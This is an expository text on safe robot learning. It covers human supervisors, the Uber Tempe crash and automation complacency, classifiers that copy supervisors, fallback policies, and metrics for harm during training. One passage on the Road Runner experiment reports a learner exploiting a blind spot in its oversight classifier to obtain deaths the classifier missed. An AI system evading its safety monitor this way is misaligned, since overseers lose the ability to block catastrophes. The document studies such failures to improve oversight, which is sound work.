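Factories have long allowed for human reaction time by slowing the robot down. ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, limits the robot to 0.25 metres a second during manual teaching at reduced speed. The person teaching also holds an *enabling device*, a three-position switch that lets the robot move only while it is held in the middle position. The robot stops if they let go or squeeze hard, so a person who panics doesn't have to choose the right reaction.

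In the drone-landing study, a supervisor who dropped the joystick would have released the trigger and left the drone flying itself. That may be unavoidable for a drone, which falls if its motors are cut, but a robot arm can use the factory arrangement, in which letting go stops the robot.

Even at the factory speed, an arm travels about 22 centimetres with the response time assumed above. A hand closer than that needs some other protection, such as a limit on force. An enabling device doesn't detect whether the person holding it is paying attention, so someone can keep the switch in the middle position while reading a message.

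*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machinery, including machines that learn. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that need assessment by an independent body. One is safety components whose behaviour evolves, fully or partly, through machine learning. A learned program that decides when to stop a robot arm near a person would be an example. A learned grasping policy on an arm with a conventional stop circuit would not qualify merely because it learns.

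According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 puts the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers no longer have to look for them in the AI Act. The AI Act's delayed rules for high-risk AI embedded in products generally begin to apply on 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline simplification omnibus packages*.

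An independent assessment can show that a stop function works when someone presses the button, but not that the person will press it in time.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's sensors and a camera facing the operator.

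| Time | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds before impact | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 seconds | Leaves a bend, 74 metres from the point of impact | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes | Still looking down |
| 1 second | Brakes still held back | Looks up |
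| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Moving at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after impact | Moving at 37 mph | Brakes |

The operator looked up 1 second before impact, too late to stop short of the pedestrian. On that road the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, so it needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph. It would have travelled another 16 metres during a response time of 0.8 seconds. The operator would therefore have had to see the pedestrian about 1.9 seconds before impact. Someone watching the road as the car left the bend would have had about two seconds to spare. The NTSB likewise concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

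The operator had a working steering wheel and brake pedal, a clear line of sight and the authority to use the controls at any moment. The car wasn't learning as it drove, but she had the same role as a supervisor during training. Her case matches the earlier example of a supervisor looking at a phone. The test met Goecks and colleagues' definition of safe learning even though a woman died.

The car's software made the operator's task harder. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. When it finally detected the emergency, it suppressed its own braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary violent braking, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. But the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. In effect,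 the car blocked an action, and because it was moving at more than 40 mph, the block let the dangerous movement continue.

Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, the car's maker, the factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, slightly more than the 1.9 seconds needed with a fast response. In 17 of 20 simulated variations, automatic braking alone would have avoided the collision.

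### Losing attention while nothing happens

While the car was moving on public roads that evening, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. If dangers arose at random moments, about a third would have begun while she was looking down, although some of those glances would have ended in time for her to react.

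She had completed a three-week training course, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a bonus for her performance. Earlier on the trip, she took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was about to hand over. This wasn't an emergency, so it doesn't show how fast she could react. Still, three seconds is nearly four times the response time assumed for the robot arm, and a car at 44 mph covers about 59 metres in that time.

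The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which means that people monitor an automatic system less carefully when it seldom fails. It cites research that found the effect in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation. People detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so supervision tends to get worse as the system improves. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Watching a programme on a phone is a more deliberate choice than letting one's mind wander, so this one case is weak evidence of how often conscientious supervisors miss something. But it shows how badly a test can go when its safety depends on one person's attention.

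Robot training creates the same conditions within a few hours. At first the robot fails constantly and the supervisor is busy. As it improves, failures become rarer and the supervisor seems to be needed less often. In the window study, the installer was in control for only 12 to 15 minutes of a three-hour training run, and takeovers usually became less frequent as the policy improved. Catching the late failures still meant watching the remaining two and three-quarter hours. A supervisor may therefore be least alert when the robot looks most competent, which is also when people are most tempted to let it move faster.

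The working conditions at Uber made lapses more likely. About five months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators per car to one, who now also had to record events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It lists as contributing factors the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

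When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car. It later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat has looked away from the road for several seconds. How much the alert helps depends on its exact delay. In the Tempe crash, an alert after three seconds would have come three seconds before impact, early enough for someone who responds in 0.8 seconds. An alert after five seconds would have come when the operator was already looking up.

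## Handing the supervisor's task to an automatic safeguard

Uber's camera alerts made it harder for an operator to look away, but somebody still had to sit in the car for every hour of testing. Learning programs that play video games may need 100 million steps of practice, and a person who takes 0.8 seconds to judge each step would need two and a half years without a break to watch them all. Real robots now learn from much less practice; the five tasks in *UniIntervene++* took 18,000 to 82,000 steps each, or 29 to 131 minutes. One person can watch one robot learn a task of that length, but a warehouse training 200 robots at once would need 200 attentive supervisors.

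Software can only take over this work if it gets its knowledge of danger from somewhere. One source is the supervisor's own past decisions.

### A classifier that copies the supervisor

In the scheme that Saunders and colleagues proposed in 2017, a person blocks dangerous actions for a few hours while software learns to do the same:

1. The learner proposes an action, and the person judges it before it takes effect.
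2. If the action is catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty instead of its usual reward.
3. The software records the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. A classifier, here a neural network that sorts actions into "block" and "allow", learns to predict the person's decisions.
5. Once the classifier does well on recorded decisions it hasn't trained on, the person leaves and the classifier does the blocking from then on.

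The classifier stays in place permanently because the learner may keep trying catastrophic actions after it has learned the task. The classifier scores each action and blocks those above a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the researchers can start with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and then raise it until the learner can make progress.

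A classifier trained this way copies the supervisor's decisions, whatever the reasons for them. In the 2017 experiments, the supervisors blocked only catastrophes. Takeovers like those in *Q-OIL* would be worse training examples because they tended to follow stalled progress.

### Results on Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari games. Two of the researchers supervised, watching every frame for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so they could keep up. The classifier then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

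| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong classifier also worked on learners it had not trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. However, the forbidden zone in Pong is just a strip of the screen, while a classifier for a robot arm would have to recognise a hand, a cracked glass and many other things.

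Road Runner is closer to that problem because the player can die in more varied ways. The scheme reduced deaths by a factor of 50, but one death per 10,000 frames is still a lot. At that rate, a robot making ten decisions a second would have an accident about every 17 minutes.

An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier did much worse. The player runs away from a coyote. A learner can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by going on to the harder second level, so it had an incentive to find deaths that the classifier didn't recognise. Deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the learner discovered that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The death rate then rose almost to the level without oversight. The classifier presumably missed these deaths because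 the top of the screen looks unlike the other places the player can be.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the classifier's 20,000 training frames and trained it again. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A supervisor's mistakes clearly matter when software copies them. It's less clear why correcting labels on old frames helped with a position that looked unlike them, and the new classifier may have misclassified situations that the learner never encountered.

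A test on past decisions can't reveal such blind spots, because the learner keeps changing and reaches situations that the supervisor never saw. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as this happens. The tests are also small. Even if a classifier caught all 120 catastrophes in a fresh test, its true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

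### Why a safer learner needs a costlier overseer

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a classifier as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the classifier has to learn from. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The total is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

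The figure is low because the untrained Pong player kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the player had avoided the zone that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 111 days of continuous watching. The person would have waited 22 hours for each example instead of about two minutes.

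Demonstrations and practice in simulation make a robot's first hours safer, but they also make its overseer harder to train, because the classifier has fewer examples to learn from. The careful robot still needs an overseer. If it makes ten decisions a second and attempts a catastrophe once in 100,000 decisions, it makes an attempt about every three hours.

Even if a person judged each observation in about 0.1 seconds, which Saunders and colleagues take to be the human limit, watching the careful Pong player would still take 14 days. Supervision takes even longer when catastrophes come late in a task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, another Atari game, the player can die by walking off a ledge. A learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and a person would have to watch for at least a year.

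One remedy is to have the learner seek out catastrophes early, which lowers ρ. On a real robot, however, the supervisor has to catch every attempt. A supervisor who misses 1% of them has a 70% chance of letting at least one through while collecting 120 examples. It is better to collect the examples in a simulator, as long as it reproduces the danger well enough.

Another remedy is to let the person rest while the robot is in familiar, safe states and call them back when it approaches an unfamiliar one. The software could also block any action that leads to an unfamiliar state and refer the action to a person to judge later. Either way, the software that decides when to involve the person must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe.

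### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues worked out in 2024 when this kind of selective supervision can succeed. In their model, a robot observes its situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The robot never finds out how risky its own actions were, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. In the long run, its chance of avoiding catastrophe should approach the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks should fall towards zero.

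The robot can only stop asking if answers carry over from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalization*:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the robot takes action a in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action there, and L is a constant. So if the mentor has shown the robot what to do in a similar situation x′, taking the same action in x is almost as safe as asking again.

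The researchers prove that this assumption isn't enough. In the worst case, a robot that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, and the robot can't infer the right action in one region from the right action in another. It can't ask about every region, so it has to guess in most, and the small risks from those guesses add up.

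The guarantee therefore also requires that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The robot can then proceed as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The robot finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is further away than a threshold ε, the robot asks and does what the mentor shows it.
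4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The robot also sometimes asks the mentor at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps getting corrections. The learning algorithm limits how often the robot's action differs from the mentor's, and the distance test limits the extra risk each time to L × ε. If L is 0.1 per metre and ε is one centimetre, each wrong action adds at most 0.001 to the probability of catastrophe, and ten add at most 0.01.

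Requests become rare because each answer also covers nearby states. If only the robot's position along a one-metre rail matters and ε is again one centimetre, about 100 answers for each possible action cover the entire rail, however long the robot practises. A longer run needs a smaller ε to keep the total risk low, so requests never stop entirely, but they make up a shrinking share of the steps.

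The trouble is that the number of neighbourhoods grows quickly with the number of things that matter. A square metre needs about 10,000 answers per action, and a cubic metre about a million. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee to robots that also have to do their task well, in a world with irreversible errors and no resets. For a run of T steps in which a situation consists of n numbers, their limit on the share of steps with a request shrinks roughly in proportion to

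T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Leaving out constants and slower-changing factors, a robot with n = 1 would ask on at most 10% of steps in a run of 10,000. The landing drone's observations consisted of 15 numbers, so its limit would be 65% in a run of a million steps and would fall to 10% only in a run of 10³² steps. These are worst-case limits, and a real drone might ask far less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

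Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It assumes that the robot observes its situation completely and measures similarity perfectly, so it needs, in effect, a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has built one, and having the robot ask for help when in doubt has the weaknesses described earlier. The researchers suggest starting the robot off with existing recordings so that the mentor doesn't have to cover every kind of situation.

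This model also assumes that time stops while the mentor answers, so the theory covers blocks better than takeovers. It assumes the mentor is available indefinitely, whereas the Atari supervisors could leave after a few hours.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

When a robot can't wait for a human supervisor, another policy can serve as its mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a theoretical learner that hands control to a trusted policy whenever its expected reward falls too low. The learner also follows trusted policies at random moments, which become less frequent over time.

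Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, built a practical system of this kind, called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy, learned in simulation or from recorded data, that stays safe but does the task less well. While the robot practises, the software checks each action that the learning policy proposes. Leaving out the discount on later costs, the action goes ahead only if

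cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost to come < d

Here d is the cost budget for the episode. The estimate assumes that the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy, and it includes a penalty for how uncertain the robot's model of the world is. If the total reaches d, the cautious policy acts instead.

Suppose the budget is 5 and a robot arm has already incurred a cost of 2. The software predicts that the next move will add 2.4, and it adds 0.8 for uncertainty. The total is 5.2, so the cautious policy takes over. After more practice, the uncertainty penalty might fall to 0.3. The total would then be 4.7, and the arm could make the same move. The cautious policy takes over less often as the model improves.

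Training also discourages the learning policy from triggering the fallback. The policy trains on episodes simulated in the learned model, and an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. From that point, the learning policy is credited only with a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would get. It therefore learns to stay within the limit wherever it can safely get more reward by itself.

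Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. This is a guarantee of training-time safety, which is what a supervisor is there to provide. It depends on several assumptions:

- The cautious policy meets the cost limit under every version of the robot's dynamics that the initial data allow.
- The true dynamics lie within the model's stated range of uncertainty.
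- The dynamics and costs change smoothly, to a known degree, and random disturbances follow a bell curve.

The practical version estimates its uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagree. If the networks all make the same mistake, the penalty is too small and the fallback may come too late.

The researchers tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car's average reward rose to about twice that of the cautious policy, and the measured costs stayed within the limit. The car made 60 decisions a second, so a supervisor with a response time of 0.8 seconds would have been 48 decisions late. An automatic fallback is therefore the more realistic protection for a machine this fast.

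SOOPER has no built-in human override. People contribute beforehand, by choosing the costs, the budget and the source of the cautious policy. A limit on expected cost can still allow a rare, severe accident, as with the arm that injured a hand once in 500 episodes. The method returns the robot to a starting state after each episode. Wendl and colleagues list stricter limits on particular states and learning without resets as open problems. A robot arm working beside people would still need a stop button, because the person who wrote the cost function may have left out a hazard.

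### Software that rescues a stuck robot

Recent work on robot arms has often tried to automate a different part of the supervisor's job. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, argue that the main burden on operators is slow, unproductive exploration and not catastrophic failure. Their system estimates how close the robot is to finishing as a value V, which is trained to rise from 0 to 1 over a successful episode. It then looks at the last eight steps:

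R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − Δᵢ)

The sum runs from i = 0 to 7, and Δᵢ is the change in V that occurred i steps ago. The system intervenes when its estimate of R reaches zero, which means recent progress has averaged no more than 0.005 per step. An arm stuck at V = 0.4 has an R of about 0.017, so the system intervenes. If V had instead risen to 0.4 at 0.01 per step, R would be about −0.017 and the arm would continue.

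To rescue the robot, the system searches a memory of earlier episodes for the most similar trouble spot. A separate recovery policy then steers the robot towards a better state that it reached later in that episode. On five tasks with a real arm, human operators controlled 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL. The finished policies succeeded in 88% of tests, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, but with 100 tests per method that difference could be due to chance.

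R does not measure danger. If an arm is making good progress towards its target but someone's hand is in the way, R is negative and the system does not intervene. The training labels don't measure danger either. A successful recording gets steadily rising values even if the arm hit something on the way, and a failed one gets zero throughout, whether the gripper missed a part or broke it. The method also assumes that the value estimates track progress and that the memory contains a similar failure. The researchers leave rare, unsafe and unfamiliar failures to a human, who can take over at any time.

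*UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, learns when to help while the robot itself is learning. A scheduler chooses among three controllers:

- the robot's own policy
- a correction that steers the arm back to a successful demonstration
- a task program that combines movements and gripper commands, using the estimated positions of objects

The scheduler receives the task reward, minus a penalty for each use of help and for long-running controllers. It could keep choosing a reliable helper even after the robot's own policy had improved. To prevent this, the system regularly forces a stretch without help and compares the robot's progress with the demonstration. These stretches get longer after several good ones in a row and shorter after a safety failure or a large deviation. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, and its success rate in separate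 tests rose from zero to 88%.

Human operators controlled an average of 0.77% of training steps across five tasks, while people and software together controlled 56%. The ring task took 131 minutes, and the operator was in control for about 24 seconds of that time. Most human takeovers came early, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states.

The operator remains an external safety override in this system, but the scheduler can't request a human takeover because that isn't one of its options. The scheduler's reward also has no separate penalty for damage. The operator therefore has to notice danger without being prompted, including when the automatic helpers are switched off.

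The low figure for human control also depends on work done before training. Someone has to provide a demonstration and a task-specific program, and the cameras have to locate the objects. When the researchers removed the program, success fell to zero on both tasks they checked, so whoever sets up the program is doing some of the operator's work.

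## Measuring harm during training

A robot can still cause harm during training even when a person or a program guards it, so researchers need a way to measure that harm. In 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed that studies report three figures: how well the final policy does the task, whether it stays within its safety limit, and how much unsafe behavior occurred over the whole of training, rather than only in separate tests.

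Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks built to go with the proposal. A robot drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. By default, the cost signal is 1 for each step with an unsafe contact or position.

### Two arms with the same total cost

A single number for all of training can't show how the harm was distributed. Suppose two robot arms, A and B, each practise for ten episodes of 100 steps at a table where a person is sitting. Each step an arm spends inside a marked zone around the person adds 1 to that episode's harm score, and the limit is 5 per episode.

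| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of arm A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Cost of arm B | 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Arm A darts in and out of the zone in every episode and never stays for more than two steps at a time. In episode 7 it hits the person's hand and injures it. Arm B moves slowly. In each of its first four episodes it enters the zone once, lingers there and touches nobody.

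In the formulas below, N is the number of episodes and d is the limit. For episode n, Cₙ is the cost, Tₙ the number of steps, kₙ the number of catastrophes and Lₙ the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

| Measure | Formula | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total catastrophes | Σ kₙ | 1 | 0 |
| Cost rate | Σ Cₙ / Σ Tₙ | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cumulative violation | Σ max(Cₙ − d, 0) / (N × d) | 0 | 0.46 |
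| Longest unsafe run | max Lₙ | 2 steps | 20 steps |
| Worst-case average | mean cost of the worst 20% of episodes | 4 | 16 |

Arm B looks worse on the last three measures and equal on cost rate. Only the first row shows that arm A injured someone.

### Counting catastrophes

The number of catastrophes matters most to the person at the table, but in a short run it depends heavily on luck. One injury in ten episodes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an underlying rate from about 0.3% to 45% per episode. Ten episodes without an injury are compatible with a rate of up to 26%. Ten episodes are therefore too few to tell which arm is more likely to hurt someone.

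A count also needs a rule for what makes one event. In one case in *Alpha* (2026), which injects faults into simulated robot-arm tasks, the monitoring software recorded 124 violations, but they belonged to only 2 incidents, which lasted 602 simulation steps in total. Merging violations up to 60 steps apart did not change the number of incidents, because each contact was continuous. If a gripper bounced repeatedly against someone's arm, the bounces could count as one incident or ten, depending on the merging rule.

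### What the cost rate averages away

The *cost rate* is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, a rate of 0.04 means that 4% of the steps were unsafe. Ray and colleagues prefer it to total cost because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also prefer it to measures that count only the cost above the limit, since an unsafe step usually carries the same risk whether or not the episode has already reached the limit.

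The cost rate is also easy to compare with the limit. In their experiments, the limit was 25 per episode and an episode had 1,000 steps, so the average training episode stayed within the limit if the cost rate was at most 0.025. For the two arms, the corresponding maximum is 5/100, or 0.05. Both arms' cost rates are within it, although arm B exceeded the limit in three of its ten episodes.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with widely varying costs can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a long run can average away early harm. If arm B practised for another 90 episodes without entering the zone, its cost rate would fall from 0.04 to 0.004, but the first four episodes would have been just as dangerous.

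Their rule for ranking training runs gives more weight to the finished policy than to the training. Any policy that ends above the limit ranks below every policy that ends within it, and the cost rate only matters among those that pass. With a limit of 25, a policy that ends at 26 ranks below one that ends at 24, even if the second did ten times as much harm during training. This order makes sense for someone choosing a finished policy, but someone deciding whether to let a robot practise near people should look at the harm during training first.

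### Separate test runs

Some studies estimate safety during training from extra evaluation runs. In simulated experiments with a pendulum and a pole on a cart, Vignola and colleagues used five evaluation runs for each training episode. They averaged the amount by which the five runs exceeded the cost limit and reported the highest average reached during training.

This is a reasonable test of their guarantee, which covers only each policy's *expected* cost. Five runs estimate that cost better than the single training episode does, but they can't show what happened in that episode. If arm A's policy from episode 7 ran five more times without touching anyone, the evaluation would not record the injury to the person's hand.

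Test runs can also differ systematically from training. In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) add random noise to the robot's actions during training so that it explores, but use the policy's average action for evaluation. A robot that just clears an obstacle in the test may therefore clip it during training. Zhan and colleagues report both the average cost per episode and the cost rate over all training steps. Their method had a lower cost rate than the two closest competitors on five of six Safety Gym tasks.

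On a real robot, evaluation runs can also cause harm. Five test runs after every training episode would give the robot six times as many chances to hit someone, and a crash in testing does as much damage as one in training. When Vignola and colleagues moved to a real remote-controlled car, they reported the cost after each of the 75 episodes of online learning.

The count also depends on the period it covers. Before those 75 episodes, the car had driven for about seven minutes, or 25,000 recorded steps, under a cautious policy. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), robots learn with the help of a recovery controller, which fell many times during its own training. With those falls included, the table shows how many times fewer falls there were than with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores safety costs.

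| Robot | One training run bears all the controller's falls | 40 runs share them |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 times fewer | 200 times fewer |
| Ant | 2.0 times fewer | 29 times fewer |
| Go1 | 2.8 times fewer | 18 times fewer |

Dividing the controller's falls among 40 robots is fair if they all use the same controller. A laboratory that trains a single Ant has only halved its falls. *SafeExplorer* points out that the controller's falls can happen in simulation or in a controlled rig, where they do less harm, so it makes sense to list them separately instead of leaving them out.

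### Cost above the limit

*Cumulative violation* adds up only the cost above the limit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) divides this excess by the limit and by the length of training, so a value of 0.5 means the excess averaged half the limit. CRAX is a benchmark of eight simulated tasks that runs on graphics processors, which makes it practical to train each method for 500 million steps and repeat the run ten times.

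One task shows particularly well why the final result isn't enough. A simulated humanoid earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost whenever it goes faster than 1.41 metres a second, with a limit of 25 per episode. Tomilin and colleagues followed four methods designed to respect such limits:

| Method | Over the limit during training? | Final cost | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | Yes | 12.0 | 2,443 |
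| PPOPID | Yes | 14.3 | 2,416 |
| P3O | Yes | 19.3 | 1,626 |
| FOCOPS | No | 3.1 | 228 |

All four methods finished within the limit, but three exceeded it during training. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. A table of final results would not show these violations.

FOCOPS stayed within the limit throughout, but it barely learned the task. A humanoid that hardly moves can't exceed a speed limit, so this result is weak evidence that the method controls speed well. Two other constrained methods, CRPO and PPOSauté, were not part of this comparison and ended above the limit, at 29.0 and 480.5.

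On two other tasks, none of the four methods, not even PPO, ever exceeded the limit, so it was too loose to test anything. Researchers should therefore report what an unprotected learner does on the same task, at least in simulation.

Cumulative violation leaves out everything below the limit, including arm A's injury. It can also miss short bursts of cost if the software averages episodes before comparing them with the limit. Arm B's value is 0.46 when calculated episode by episode. Averaging its costs in groups of five gives 8 and 0, which lowers the value to 0.30, and averaging all ten gives 4, which lowers it to zero. The CRAX training curves have one point per million steps, or 500 full-length episodes of the humanoid task, so a value of zero doesn't prove that every episode stayed within the limit.

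### Long runs of unsafe steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that long violations should count more than brief ones. A robot can learn where the edge of a forbidden zone is by briefly crossing it, but if it stays deep inside the zone, it learns less about the edge and, in their view, does more harm.

Their measure, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), works as follows:

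1. For each training episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest value in each batch of episodes, where a batch is the set of episodes collected between updates of the policy.
3. Average these values over the batches.

In their experiments, they calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the worst tenth of the batches. On a simulated circling task, the results disagree with the cost rate:

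| Method | Episodes per batch | Cost rate | EMCC in each third of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 20 | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 |
| WCSAC | 1 | 0.18 | 0.84, 0.56, 0.64 |
| SAC-Lag | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 |

SAC-Lag had the highest cost rate of the three, with a third of its steps unsafe, but it was the safest by EMCC. Eckel and colleagues emphasise its contrast with TRPO-Lag, which isn't quite a fair comparison because TRPO-Lag's EMCC uses the worst of 20 episodes in each batch, while SAC-Lag's uses a single episode. In Arm B, the average EMCC rises from 0.04 with one episode per batch to 0.20 with all ten episodes in one batch. WCSAC is a better comparison because it also has one episode per batch, and its ranking against SAC-Lag still reverses between the two measures.

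On another task, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. CPO had ten episodes per batch, which should have raised its EMCC, so the real gap is probably wider. These results come from only three training runs per method. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for a final score on their own tasks extended about 40% either side of the mean with three runs and about 22% with five.

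EMCC can also be low when a robot behaves unsafely. On one task with a forbidden circle, TRPO-Lag learned to go straight through the circle towards the goal. The crossing was short, so TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC of the five methods tested in the last two thirds of training. It also had the highest cost rate, and its final policy had a cost of 9.4 per episode against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues suggest reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which shows the high cost in cases like this.

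### The worst episodes

A worst-case average looks only at the most costly episodes. Statisticians call it the *conditional value at risk*:

CVaR = E[ C | C ≥ q ]

Here C is the cost of an episode and q is the threshold that the worst fraction α of episodes reach or exceed. With α at 20%, the measure uses only the two worst of ten episodes and equals 16 for arm B and 4 for arm A.

Eckel and colleagues used this measure on finished policies, with α at 50%. On one navigation task, policies trained with CPO had an average cost of 42.6 per episode, and the worst half of episodes averaged 85.2. Since the second number is exactly twice the first, the other half must have had no cost. The average alone would not distinguish this from a moderate cost in every episode, even though the worst half averaged more than three times the limit of 25.

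The same calculation works on training episodes, but it depends on a small part of the data. The worst 1% of 200 episodes is two episodes, so their average may change a great deal from one training run to the next. The average also doesn't show when the bad episodes happened, so a robot whose worst episodes all came at the start can get the same result as one that is getting worse.

### What 200 clean episodes establish

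For true catastrophes, the most common result is that none happened. If the chance of a crash is p per episode, the chance of N episodes in a row without one is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to δ gives the highest crash rate that the clean record leaves plausible at a confidence of 1 − δ:

p = 1 − δ^(1/N)

With 200 clean episodes and δ at 5%, the upper bound p on the failure rate is about 1.5%. At 95% confidence, p is approximately 3/N, where N is the number of clean episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates the reliability of trained policies, uses the exact formula to show that about 45 clean episodes rule out a failure rate above 5% at 90% confidence. Ruling out the same rate at 95% confidence takes 59.

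A single crash in the 200 episodes would raise the upper limit from 1.5% to about 2.35%. Showing that a robot crashes in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 episodes without a crash, and showing fewer than one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. For the landing drone, whose episodes last up to 48 seconds, 300,000 episodes could mean nearly six months of continuous flight.

These calculations assume that every episode carries the same risk. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) makes this assumption explicit for finished policies, treating each run as a coin toss with a fixed chance of success. During training, the policy keeps changing, and so does its chance of crashing. The 1.5% limit then applies to the average crash rate over the 200 episodes, which may differ greatly from the current policy's rate.

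Suppose the first 190 episodes carried no risk of a crash, and then an update produced a policy that crashes in 20% of episodes. The average risk over all 200 episodes is 1%, and there is an 11% chance that the last ten pass without a crash. The engineer would then have a record of 200 clean episodes, but only the last ten tested the current policy, and ten clean episodes can't rule out a crash rate as high as 26%.

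The supervisor can change too. Suppose a robot gets into danger in 10% of episodes and an alert supervisor rescues it 95% of the time. The crash rate is 0.5%, and the chance of 200 episodes without a crash is about 37%. If a less experienced supervisor takes over the same robot and rescues it only 70% of the time, the crash rate rises to 3%, twice the limit calculated from the clean record.

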